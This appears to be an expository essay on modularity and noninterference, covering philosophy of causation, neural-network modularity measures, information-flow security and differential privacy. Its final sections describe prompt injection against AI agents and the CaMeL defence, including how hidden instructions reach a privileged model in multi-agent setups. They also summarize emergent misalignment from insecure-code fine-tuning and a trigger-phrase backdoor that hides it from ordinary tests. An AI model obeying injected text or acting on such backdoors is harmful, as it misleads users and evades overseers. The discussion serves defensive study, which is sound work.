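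Loops are harder to analyze. Suppose three variables form a ring, and each is a function of the previous one and its own noise. Richardson and colleagues prove that in any compatible distribution, the uncertainties left in each mechanism's outputs once its inputs are known can't add up to more than the total uncertainty in all the variables. Two fair coins and their parity violate this limit. Each variable has 1 bit of uncertainty left when we know one other, which makes 3 bits, but all three together have only 2 bits because the coins determine the parity. So no ring of independent mechanisms could produce them.

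Oddly, adding a third coin changes this. If all three variables also record its result, the two sums both equal 3 bits, and Richardson and colleagues give noise variables that let the ring produce the distribution. The third coin can carry information around the ring, even though it looks irrelevant to the parity. So it isn't always easy to tell by eye whether independent mechanisms could have produced some data.

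Compatibility concerns the independent-noise requirement. It doesn't establish that mechanisms can be replaced separately, because different causal models can produce the same distribution but respond differently to interventions. In a model without loops, however, independent noise lets us calculate the effect of an intervention. Suppose that whether Cheryl eats a banana depends on her potassium deficiency and on independent noise, such as what is in her kitchen. On some days, the noise would lead her to eat one with or without the deficiency. These days are equally likely whether or not she has the deficiency, so her probability of a migraine on them is 0.26, the same as when someone makes her eat a banana. Richardson and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

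### Do all causes come in modules?

Some philosophers hold that modularity is part of what causation is. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defend the causal Markov condition by arguing that anyone who thinks of causes as ways to manipulate effects is committed to it. Hausman's motive is practical. He says people need a concept of causation because "human beings are actors, not just spectators", and they can't work out from laws alone what an intervention will do.

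Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, objects that ordinary devices often aren't modular. Cartwright is criticizing a version of modularity in which each effect has its own special cause, which can give the effect any value in its range whatever the rest of the system is doing. These special causes must not constrain one another and must be statistically independent, so this version includes both free settings and independent noise. In a toaster, the same lever opens the rack and breaks the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever and has to move with it, so the toaster has no special cause that moves only the rack, even though the lever causes the rack to move.

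Cartwright adds that universal modularity would rule out some devices for no good reason, such as a bomb that can't be defused or a mechanism sealed in a vacuum so that any attempt to reach one step disturbs them all. Someone who believes in universal modularity must say either that such devices can't exist or that their steps don't cause one another.

Hausman replies that the lever is only part of the cause. The complete cause includes helpful conditions and the absence of disturbances, and two effects are unlikely to share all of these. The bolts, for example, matter to the rack but not to the circuit. Cartwright answers that the bolts are part of what makes the device this kind of toaster, so they never vary among toasters that match the design. A real factory will make some toasters with missing bolts, but we have no reason to expect those faults to be independent of other faults. Disturbances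 don't solve the problem either, because many of them break the connection between cause and effect instead of adjusting the effect.

She also denies that we need modularity to learn about causes or use them. Suppose that giving patients a pill raises the level of a drug in their blood by 2 units and their recovery score by 10 points, and that a dummy pill raises the score by 4 points because patients expect to improve. If the effects of the drug and the expectation add up, the drug accounts for 6 points, or 3 per unit. Researchers can work this out without finding a way to give the drug that leaves expectations unchanged, provided they know how much expectation adds to the score.

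Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, requires less than a special cause for every effect. It must be possible in principle to change how one component behaves without necessarily changing how the others behave, even if nobody can do it in practice. His example is a block that slides down a slope with acceleration

a = g sin φ − μ g cos φ,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, φ is the angle of the slope and μ measures friction. On a slope of 30 degrees, greasing the surface so that μ falls from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the acceleration from about 2.4 to 4.1 metres per second squared. The grease changes the friction term and leaves the gravity term alone. Making the slope steeper changes both terms, but that isn't a failure of modularity, because the same two rules still apply to the new angle.

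If changing one supposed component always changes the rule for another, Woodward takes this as a sign that we have divided the system into the wrong parts. In the toaster, for example, we could treat the lever and the bolted rack as one part. *A Theory of Structural Determination* similarly offers an account meant to guarantee that any correct model is modular. Modularity then helps us choose between models, but this universal claim becomes very hard to refute, since any apparent exception counts against the model instead. Someone who says that a particular system is modular still has to specify its parts in advance.

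### Overriding a part and redesigning it

Cartwright later used the example of a carburettor, which mixes fuel with air in an engine. The geometry of its chamber affects several of its causal laws, so an engineer who redesigns the chamber to change one law will change others too. Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, replies that an intervention can override the result of a law without altering the law's parameters.

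Two falling objects both accelerate at g. Although nobody can change g for only one of them, a person can catch the first and hold it still while the second keeps falling. The hand adds a force that exactly cancels the first object's weight. In the same way, a flow regulator could fix the fuel flow in the carburettor without changing the chamber.

Pearl and Cartwright are partly talking about different changes. The falling objects violate free settings because they always share one value of g. They allow separate replacement if "replacement" means overriding an outcome, but not if it means giving one object a different law of gravity. A mechanic who wants to hold the fuel flow steady can rely on Pearl's sense of modularity, but an engineer who wants to redesign the chamber needs Cartwright's warning.

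Pearl also distinguishes symbolic from physical modularity. A mathematician can replace one equation in a model even if no one can carry out the corresponding change. For example, a government may be able to ban cigarette advertising but have no direct way to stop people from smoking. It still makes sense to define the effect of smoking on cancer, and researchers can sometimes work it out from changes that are feasible. This is a good defence of the definition, but it isn't evidence that a real device is modular. Cartwright worries that real policies bring side effects. Pearl accepts this, and thinks the way to predict the result of such a policy is to analyse it as a combination of simpler, ideal interventions.

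The argument that modularity implies the causal Markov condition has been less successful. Hausman and Woodward rebuilt their original argument in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), acknowledging that Cartwright had exposed gaps in it. In *From metaphysics to method* (2006), Cartwright objects that the new proof is also invalid. She adds that its premise is that any relationship which passes a certain test is causal, not that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) agrees that the argument is invalid, partly because it uses a principle about pairwise independence, and finds that its conclusion is weaker than the Markov condition. A reformulated version is valid but, according to the comment, probably provides little new insight.

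Separate replacement doesn't by itself lead to the Markov condition. In the bakery, the baker can replace either oven without affecting the other, yet fluctuations in the mains voltage make their temperatures correlated. A model that leaves out the voltage has no cause to explain this correlation. Ruling out such cases requires a further assumption. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, appeal to the expectation that correlations don't arise spontaneously, so a correlation with no cause in the model suggests that the model has left one out.

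### Two modules that read the same input

The same distinctions apply to neural networks. Suppose a network looks at photographs and answers two questions: is the left half brighter than usual, and is the right half brighter than usual? One module computes the brightness of the left half, A, and another computes the brightness of the right half, B:

A = S + e₁ and B = S + e₂.

S is the overall light in the scene, and e₁ and e₂ are the differences between each half and the whole scene. All three are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. S has a variance of 4, and e₁ and e₂ each have a variance of 1. A and B therefore each have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is 0.8.

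To remove a module, we replace its output with its average value, which makes its answer a guess.

| Network | Correct about left half | Correct about right half |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| Without the left module | 50% | 100% |
| Without the right module | 100% | 50% |

Each removal damages only one task, so the correlation doesn't refute modularity. It comes from the photographs, not from any connection between the modules. A probe trained on the right module's output could answer the question about the left half correctly about 80% of the time, but that wouldn't refute modularity either, because the network never uses that output for that question.

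A lack of correlation doesn't establish modularity. Suppose two modules multiply separate, independent inputs by the same stored weight, as many image networks do to save memory. Their outputs are independent, but changing the weight changes both modules. As with the falling objects, a researcher can still override one output without changing the other. Researchers who replace activations can therefore find two modules where those who edit weights find one. Ordinary weights that the network stores separately can take any values, so they have free settings, but that doesn't determine which combinations training will produce.

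Independent noise matters most when the modules are whole models or programs. In a voting system made up of several AI-written programs, an engineer can replace any one program without altering the others. But Nogueira and colleagues found that such programs often fail on the same problems, so their failures are not independent.

### What the measurements of modularity measure

Researchers look for modules inside networks in several ways, and the methods provide evidence for different claims.

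| Method | What it measures | Bearing on the three requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering of weights | whether strong connections stay within groups of neurons | none directly, though it suggests which parts to replace |
| Ablation | which outputs change when a part is missing | separate replacement, for removal only |
| Routing | which inputs go to which part | none directly, though an unused part can't affect the output |
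| Parameter decomposition | whether a few components of the weights are enough for each input | separate replacement, for removal on the inputs tested |

Clustering treats neurons as points and the sizes of their weights as the strengths of the links between them, then looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between. But these strengths depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Many networks use neurons that output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we multiply all the weights into such a neuron by 10 and divide all the weights out of it by 10, the network computes exactly the same function. A neuron that had links of strength 1 to each of two groups could then have a link of 10 to one and 0.1 to the other, so a clustering program may assign it to a different group. The score can therefore change when only the description of the network does, and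 the textbook definitions of exogeneity that Pearl criticizes have the same problem.

Ablation tests a change to the network itself. If the output stays the same, the removed part may still matter, because the network may have another copy of the information, as in Jiang's experiments. A change in the output isn't necessarily evidence against modularity either. Mueller and colleagues found that steering one feature of a small language model also changed other concepts, but that the effects of steering two features added up. Each feature therefore had nearly the same effect whether or not they had also steered the other, as we would expect if the features could be replaced separately. "Modular features" could mean features that can be replaced separately or features that each affect only one concept. These results support the first reading and count against the second.

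In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each word or word fragment to a few of them. If one expert receives mostly computer code and another mostly French, the routing records show only a statistical dependence between the type of text and the choice of expert. This isn't enough to call the experts a code module and a French module, because the records would look the same if the two experts had identical weights, and swapping them would then change nothing.

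If the router never picks an expert while the model processes a text, changing that expert cannot affect the result, provided the router stays the same. But an expert rarely goes unused for a whole text unless the experts are specialized. Suppose a layer has eight experts and the router picks two at random for each word. A given expert has a 75% chance of going unused for any one word, but only a 0.3% chance of going unused for all of a 20-word prompt.

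Parameter decomposition, a more recent method, doesn't assume that a module is a group of neurons. It writes the network's weights as a sum of components and looks for a sum in which each input needs only a few of them. For example, suppose a layer multiplies its input by a grid of four weights, which we can split in two:

| | Original weights | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
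| Top row | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, −1 |
| Bottom row | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |

The first component produces all of the output (4, 4) for the input (1, 1), and the second produces all of the output (2, −2) for the input (1, −1). If the network only receives multiples of these two inputs, we can delete either component without changing the outputs for inputs that use the other. Clustering wouldn't find these modules, because every weight belongs partly to both.

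But the input (1, 0) uses both components, and its output (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2) from the first and (1, −1) from the second. A network that receives such inputs doesn't split in this way, so a decomposition that works on one set of data may fail on another. Even where it works, it shows only that deleting a component doesn't affect the outputs for inputs that don't use it. Replacing a component, as happens when developers train a network further, can have effects that deletion doesn't reveal. If the replacement for the second component responds to (1, 1), it will change the output for that input, which the original component didn't affect.

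## What does it take for one part of a system not to interfere with another?

In the strictest sense, one part of a system doesn't interfere with another if no change to the first changes the second. Computer security researchers have worked on this requirement since the 1970s, because secrets stored in a system shouldn't affect what outsiders can see. They also defined weaker requirements, some about which combinations can occur and some about probabilities, and found cases in which each gives the wrong answer.

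### Secret inputs and public outputs

Passwords and permissions control who can open a file, but as Chong explains in *Language-Based Security*, they typically don't control what happens to the information afterwards. Researchers therefore study how information flows through a program.

The main definition used today goes back to strong dependency, which Cohen introduced in 1976. An output strongly depends on an input if changing only that input between two runs of the program can change the output. The program is secure if no public output strongly depends on a secret input.

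Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference applies the same idea to systems with several users. Suppose a hospital's computer takes diagnoses from doctors and appointment queries from a receptionist, who isn't allowed to see diagnoses. To check one history of inputs, delete all the diagnoses and run the system again on what remains. The receptionist must see exactly the same screens. If the system books longer appointments for cancer patients, the screens will differ, so the diagnoses interfere with them. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, writes the condition as

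out(u, I) = out(u, I*),

where out(u, I) is what user u sees after the inputs I, and I* is the same list without the inputs from users with higher clearance than u. For a program s with one secret input x and other inputs a, Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018), in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, simplify this to s(x₁, a) = s(x₂, a) for every x₁, x₂ and a. Noninterference is therefore "no effect" in every individual case, and it has a direction. The receptionist's queries can affect the doctors' screens.

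The definition covers only the inputs and outputs that someone has chosen to include. One of Chong's examples is a program that runs forever if a secret number is positive and otherwise stops. It never produces two different results, so it meets the basic definition, but anyone who can tell whether it has stopped learns whether the number is positive. Running time, heat and power consumption can also reveal secrets.

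McLean points out that secret outputs need protection too. A system that turns a public number into a secret encryption key has no secret inputs, so it could publish every key and still satisfy noninterference.

### When every secret remains possible

Sutherland proposed a different requirement, nondeducibility. If a secret h and a public output l each have positive probability, then P(h | l) must also be positive, so someone who sees l can't rule out h. This is variation independence applied to a support, also called factorized support.

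Logical compatibility is too weak to prevent leaks. Suppose a secret bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a program outputs the correct bit 99% of the time, whichever value it has. Every combination of secret and output is possible, so the two are logically compatible, but anyone who sees the output can guess the secret with 99% accuracy.

| | Output is 0 | Output is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret is 0 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
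| Secret is 1 | 0.005 | 0.495 |

All four combinations can occur, so the program satisfies nondeducibility. Chong measures a leak as the observer's uncertainty about the secret before seeing the output minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and the output leaves

−0.99 × log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 × log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

The program therefore leaks about 0.92 bits. If it outputs the bit three times with independent errors, the majority value is correct 99.97% of the time, but either secret is still possible.

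Generalized noninterference, a version for programs whose inputs don't fully determine their outputs, has the same weakness. It requires every public result that can occur with one secret to be possible with every other secret. In an example from Chong, a program draws a number from 0 to 999. If the number is 0, the program outputs a random bit, and otherwise it outputs the last binary digit of the secret. Either output is possible with any secret, so the program meets the requirement. But if all the numbers are equally likely and so are both values of the random bit, the output matches the secret digit 99.95% of the time.

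A specification may list a program's possible outputs without giving their probabilities. Suppose it allows the program to output either 42 or 7, whatever the secret is. A programmer could follow the specification by outputting 42 when a secret bit is 1 and 7 when it is 0, which would leak the bit. Someone who checked only that the specification makes both outputs compatible with every secret would miss this leak.

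Probabilistic noninterference is stronger because it requires the secret to have no effect on the distribution of public outputs. The noisy copy fails because it outputs 1 with probability 0.99 for one secret and 0.01 for the other.

Nondeducibility can also be too strict, because variation independence is symmetric. McLean describes a system in which a public user chooses a number, and a user with higher clearance sees it and must choose a different one. The two numbers can never match, so the system violates nondeducibility. But the information flows only from the public user to the one with higher clearance, which is harmless.

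### A changing output that reveals nothing

Strict noninterference forbids some outputs that reveal nothing. One-time pad encryption outputs the parity of each message bit and a random key bit, so flipping the message bit while the key stays the same always flips the output. But if each key bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the output is statistically independent of the message. The encryption therefore violates strict noninterference on every run but satisfies probabilistic noninterference exactly.

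A biased key would leak some information about the message, and reusing a key can be worse. Chong gives a program that encrypts a public message and a secret message with the same key, then publishes the public message and both encrypted texts. With parity encryption, anyone can recover the key from the public message and its encrypted version, and then read the secret. With stronger encryption, whether an attacker can read the secret depends on how much computation they can do.

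Many useful systems also have to reveal a little about their secrets. A cash machine that rejects a wrong PIN violates noninterference, because a thief who tries it learns that one of the 10,000 possible PINs is wrong. If all PINs are equally likely, a single guess leaks about 0.0015 bits on average. A shop may also print the last four digits of a card number on a receipt. Sabelfeld and Myers allow for such cases with delimited release, where the designers list the facts about the secrets that the program may reveal. If two sets of secrets agree on every listed fact, the public outputs must be the same for both.

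### When users can respond

A system can be safe when users choose their secrets in advance but unsafe when they choose them in response to what they see. Clark and Hunt (2008), in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, compare two programs that publish the parity of a user's secret bit and a random bit. The first program shows the user the random bit after the user enters the secret bit, while the second shows it before, so the user can choose the secret bit in response.

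In both programs, every public output is compatible with every secret input. But in the second, the user can control the output. To publish a 1, the user enters 1 after seeing a random 0, and 0 after seeing a random 1. By choosing each output this way, the user can send a message of any length without errors.

The user may not know about a leak. In an example that Clark and Hunt credit to David Sands, a website assures Alice that it never sends her card number to Bob. It then gives her a "special offer" code, which is her encrypted card number, and invites her to enter it later for a discount. When she does, the site decrypts it and sends the result to Bob. Whatever Bob receives is compatible with any card number, because Alice could have typed something other than the code. But people who want a discount usually type the code they were given, so Bob has probably received her card number.

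Clark and Hunt therefore base their definition on strategies, which are rules for choosing each input in response to what has happened so far. Changing Alice's strategy must not change what Bob could see. They prove that for deterministic programs, checking fixed sequences of inputs is enough. A user who knows such a program can predict what it will show and plan every input in advance.

### Correlation without a leak

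Public data can also match secret data without any leak. McLean describes a system in which, whenever a public user writes something, the system records it in a secret audit file and then writes it to a public file. The audit file at one moment therefore predicts the public file at the next. But both files get their contents from the public user, and the secret file doesn't influence the public one. McLean concludes that a breach requires both statistical and causal dependence.

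| System | Does every secret stay possible? | Is the output independent of the secret? | Does changing the secret leave the output alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that is right 99% of the time | yes | no | no |
| Message combined with a fair key | yes | yes | no |
| Public file with a secret audit file | no | no | yes |

Only the noisy copy has both kinds of dependence. The table also explains why a test for just one kind can be misleading.

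Datta and colleagues identify a condition under which the statistical and causal tests agree. Suppose a program receives a secret input that is statistically independent of its other inputs, and every value of the secret has positive probability. Then the secret has no effect on the distribution of the output exactly when the secret and the output are statistically independent.

If the secret is correlated with the other inputs, a rule that the output must not correlate with the secret can forbid much more than a rule that the secret must not affect the output. Datta and colleagues give the example of releasing whether someone smokes when the secret is whether they have cancer. Smoking is often public knowledge, and the release needn't use any medical records. But a rule against any correlation with cancer would forbid it, because smoking and cancer are correlated.

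### One person's data in a survey

Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006 under another name, relaxes noninterference by allowing small effects. An organization that publishes survey results must use a randomized procedure in which, for any possible database and output,

P(output | database) ≤ e^ε × P(output | database with one person's record changed).

The organization chooses ε. If ε is 0.1, changing one record can multiply the probability of any output by at most about 1.105. If ε is 0, changing a record does not change the probability of any output, which is probabilistic noninterference. One way to publish a count is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the published number would be off by about 10 on average.

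Researchers have disagreed about whether this guarantee assumes that different people's records are independent. Tschantz, Sen and Datta argue in *SoK* that it doesn't, and that the disagreement comes from confusing correlation with causation. They imagine that Ada and her son Byron both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. Changing Ada's record doesn't change Byron's, so the probability of any published result changes by at most a factor of e^ε, however similar their records are.

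Learning Ada's record also gives information about Byron's, and both records influence the result, so the probability of a given result can differ by a factor of up to e^(2ε) between cases where Ada's record is positive and cases where it is negative. If ten relatives always had the same status, the limit would be e^(10ε), or about 2.72 when ε is 0.1. Differential privacy limits this factor to e^ε only with a further assumption, such as that the records are independent or that the observer already knows all the other records.

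Tschantz and colleagues also distinguish Ada's record from her actual health. If she had the disease, Byron might have inherited it, so changing her health could affect the result through both their records. The guarantee covers only the data she supplies.

They prove that differential privacy is equivalent to the condition

P(O = o | do(D = d)) ≤ e^ε × P(O = o | do(D = d′))

for every person's record D, all values d and d′, every output o and every population. One population isn't enough. Suppose people can answer 0, 1 or 2, and the procedure behaves differently only when two people both answer 2. In a population where nobody answers 2, changing one record has no effect, so an experiment there would miss the problem. This is a dormant effect, which appears only when someone changes two records together.

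### What other people's data reveal

Limiting the effect of a person's record doesn't prevent others from learning about that person. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) gives the example of Rick, a smoker who takes part in a study of smoking and cancer in the early 1950s. The study concludes that smoking causes lung cancer, and his insurance company might then raise his premiums.

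The study would have reached the same conclusion without Rick. If 150 of its 1,000 smokers had cancer, leaving out one healthy smoker would change the rate from 15% to 15.02%. Rick would therefore face the same harm whether or not he took part. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) likewise counts an unwanted inference as a privacy breach only if including the person's own data caused it.

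Tschantz and colleagues accept that the other inferences can still do harm. Someone who worries about how others might use a study gains little by refusing to take part, and would have to persuade other people to refuse as well.

Dwork and Naor proved that no useful data release can meet some critics' demand for a guarantee that observers will learn nothing sensitive about anyone, whatever background knowledge those observers have. In their example, an observer knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Publishing the average height of Lithuanian women then reveals Gross's height to that observer, even if no one measured her.

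It can also be unclear which data belong to one person. In an example from Kifer and Machanavajjhala, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two then connect on it. Removing Bob's own data leaves their connection in place, although it wouldn't exist if he had never joined. Limiting the effect of Bob's data therefore doesn't limit the full effect of his decision to join.

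### Keeping untrusted text from steering an agent

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as email or a database. It often has to read text from strangers, and an attacker can hide instructions in that text for the agent to follow. Developers want to keep this untrusted text from affecting the agent's actions, so the text corresponds to the secret input and the actions to the public output.

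CaMeL, a defence from 2025, separates the planning from the reading. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts:

1. A privileged model turns the user's request into a plan, written as a program.
2. A quarantined model processes untrusted text but can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before each use of a tool.

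Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in some meeting notes. Hidden instructions in the notes can't add a step that deletes files, because the privileged model wrote the plan without reading the notes. But they could lead the quarantined model to return the wrong address. The agent would then follow the correct plan but send the report to a stranger. The policy is meant to prevent this, for example by allowing confidential reports to go only to colleagues.

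The design therefore provides noninterference for the plan, but not for the data that the plan uses. Like delimited release, it allows some effects, since an agent that ignored the notes couldn't find the address. If the notes determine which of two branches the plan follows, an attacker may also be able to influence that choice. The separation also doesn't make untrusted text true, so an accurate summary of a false web page will repeat its falsehoods.

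*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks with comparable task performance on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in material that agents read. However, Debenedetti and colleagues, who developed CaMeL, reported that it completed fewer tasks than an undefended system, 77% compared with 84%.

The main alternative is to train or prompt a model to ignore hostile instructions, which gives no formal guarantee. A low failure rate on a fixed set of tests is also less reassuring when an attacker is searching for failures. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, at least one of 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

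CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the privileged model never reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how this can fail when several agents work together. In its example, a database agent and a coordinating agent both receive a hostile instruction through a tool, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted data. But an email agent's privileged model reads the instruction directly, which lets the attacker change that agent's plan and obtain private information.

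Security researchers had a similar problem with generalized noninterference. McLean reports that McCullough rejected it as a definition of security because it isn't composable, meaning that two systems can each satisfy it while the system formed by connecting them does not. A claim that an agent is secure therefore needs to cover the messages it receives from other agents.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* suggests that separating plans from data will probably reduce usefulness by less as models get better at planning and writing code. Better planning wouldn't remove the need to identify which text is trusted.

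### Changing one behaviour and leaving the others alone

Developers often fine-tune a model by training it further on a small set of examples, or edit its weights to change a particular fact. They usually want its other behaviours to stay the same.

When someone edits one fact in a model, some of its other behaviours have to change too. If the edit moves a museum's opening time from 9:00 to 10:00, the model should also stop answering that the museum is open at 9:30, because that answer is logically incompatible with the new time. A claim that an edit has no unwanted side effects therefore needs a list of what should stay the same.

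One way to protect a behaviour is to change the weights only in directions perpendicular to its gradient. The gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which a score L changes as each weight changes. If δ is the change to the weights, then L changes by approximately

∇L · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H contains the second derivatives of L, which describe how the gradient itself changes. If δ is perpendicular to the gradient, the first term is zero, but the second may not be.

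Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, which both start at 0, and the protected score is L = u + v². The gradient at the start is (1, 0), so a change to v alone is perpendicular to it. Raising v to 0.1 changes L by only 0.01, but a step ten times as long changes L by 1, which is a hundred times as much. After the first small step, the gradient is (1, 0.2), so a further change to v alone is no longer perpendicular to it. Developers can reduce this problem by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one.

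The problem is worse when L is an error that training has already minimized. Its gradient is then zero, so every direction counts as perpendicular to it, and an edit that ruins the behaviour would pass the test as easily as a harmless one.

Perpendicular gradients may not protect a behaviour even to first order, because many training methods don't move the weights exactly along the gradient. Adam, a popular method, adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and its first step changes all weights with a nonzero gradient by almost the same amount. Suppose two scores have gradients (3, 1) and (1, −3), which are perpendicular. To reduce the first score, Adam might lower both weights by 0.01. The second score then rises by −0.01 + 0.03 = 0.02.

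Whether an edit appears to interfere also depends on the score used to measure it. Developers typically average a score over many test prompts, so an edit can leave the average unchanged while making the model refuse more often on half of the prompts and less often on the other half. The edit can also change the score on a prompt outside the test set if that prompt's gradient is not perpendicular to the edit.

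### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On eight selected questions that had nothing to do with code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. A 2026 version in *Nature* reports rates of up to 50% in some models.

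Training on insecure code wasn't enough by itself to cause the misaligned answers. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same kind of code produced almost no misaligned answers. The side effect depended on the context in which the model learned to write the code, so no one could have predicted the difference by examining only the code.

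The effect can also be dormant. Betley and colleagues trained another model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present, but almost never without it. Developers who didn't know the phrase could run many ordinary tests and conclude that the training had no side effects.

Developers can guarantee noninterference for some requests by keeping the original model and using the fine-tuned one only for code. If a fixed program sends all other requests to the original model, fine-tuning can't affect those answers, because the system never uses the new weights to produce them. The guarantee doesn't cover a question that the program mistakes for a coding request, or a conversation in which the original model reads something the fine-tuned model wrote.
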